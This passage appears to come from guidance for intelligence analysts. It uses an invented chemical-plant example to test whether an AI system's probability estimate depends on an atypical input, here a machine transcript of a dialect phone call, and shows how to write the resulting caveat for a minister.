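To decide whether a flag should go any further, the analyst needs to know whether the finding relies on the atypical input. In an invented example, an AI system reads five reports about a foreign chemical plant and gives a 90% chance that it will start making missile fuel by June. The first four reports are typical of the material on which the agency has tested the system. The fifth is a machine transcript of a phone call in a mountain dialect. The analyst runs the system again without each report in turn:

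| Report removed | Estimate | UK term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Highly likely |
| 1. Satellite images | 85% | Highly likely |
| 2. Customs records | 84% | Highly likely |
| 3. Trade magazine article | 89% | Highly likely |
| 4. Diplomat's cable | 87% | Highly likely |
| 5. Phone transcript | 69% | Likely |

The finding relies on the transcript of the call. The odds are 9 to 1 with the transcript and about 2.2 to 1 without it, so the system treats the call as strong evidence that raises the odds about fourfold.

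The Yardstick is a convenient test of whether a change matters, but the analyst shouldn't use it alone, because a fall from 80% to 75% changes the term while a fall from 75% to 55% does not. The analyst could also treat any fall of ten points or more as important. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the analyst should first run the system several times with all five reports. If those estimates vary between 86% and 92%, a result of 85% after removing the satellite images means little, but 69% is clearly different.

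The 69% is the estimate the system would have made without the call, not a corrected version of the 90%. If the analyst thinks the transcript is as likely to be accurate as useless, a rough estimate is halfway between the two figures, or about 80%. If the software has garbled a remark that the plant is closing, the right figure is below 69%.

### Writing the caveat

A caveat should identify what is atypical, what the agency compared it with, how it affects the finding and what check would help. The analyst's version can be technical:

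| Part | Annotation |
|---|---|
| What is atypical | Report 5, a machine transcript of a call in a mountain dialect |
| Compared with what | The 600 calls on which we tested the transcription software, three of them in this dialect |
| Effect on the finding | Without report 5, the estimate falls from 90% to 69% ("highly likely" to "likely"). Without any other single report, it stays at 84% or more |
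| Suggested check | Ask a speaker of the dialect to listen to the two minutes about June |

The comparison is with the agency's own tests because, as with most language models, the agency may have no access to the training data. If a linguist confirms the transcript before the assessment is due, the minister doesn't need to hear about it. If not, the assessment could include this text:

> The plant is likely to start making missile fuel by June. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because four reports support it but none comes from inside the plant. A phone call also points to June, but we have not relied on it because we have barely tested the transcription software on the dialect spoken in the call. A linguist will check the recording by Thursday. If the transcript is accurate, we will change "likely" to "highly likely".

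The text covers all four parts of the annotation and keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as the US directive requires. It also tells the minister what waiting until Thursday might achieve.

The analyst could instead have written "highly likely" and lowered the confidence rating because of the transcript. Either choice is defensible, but doing both would count the same doubt twice. In the text above, the transcript affects only the likelihood, and the confidence is moderate for a different reason.

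### When removal misleads

Removing reports one at a time can miss a finding's reliance on atypical data when either of two atypical reports is enough to support the finding. Suppose the agency records a second call in the same dialect, and its transcript also mentions June. With both transcripts, the estimate is 91%. Removing either one lowers it only to 90%, so the finding seems to rely on neither. Removing both lowers it to 69%.

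The analyst should remove the flagged reports both one at a time and all together. If the analyst only removes them together, the effects of a report that supports the finding and one that counts against it could cancel out. Testing every combination is practical for two or three flagged reports, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 63 for six reports.

A report can also affect the estimate after the analyst removes it. If the trade magazine had heard about the call, its article would repeat the same claim and look like independent corroboration, so the estimate might stay high without the transcript. The same can happen within an agency when one AI system summarises a transcript and another uses the summary. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can build up in this way. The analyst has to remove everything derived from the atypical report, which is possible only if the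 agency has recorded the source of each piece of information.

The hardest errors to detect occur when the system misinterprets evidence. Suppose a caller says that a plant has cancelled its fuel order, but the transcription software garbles the sentence and the system doesn't use it. Removing the transcript wouldn't change the finding, so the finding wouldn't appear to rely on the call, even though a correct transcript would overturn it. Analysts should therefore be able to see every atypical input, including those that seem to make no difference, and have someone check any that could contain important evidence against the finding.

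Finally, a report can still influence an analyst who has read it, even after it is removed from the system. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an early AI report of an imminent attack, which continues to influence decision-makers after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. McMahon cites studies in which many office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own. If the analyst, rather than the system, makes the final judgement, a fairer test is to give the other four reports to a colleague who hasn't seen the transcript and compare the two conclusions.
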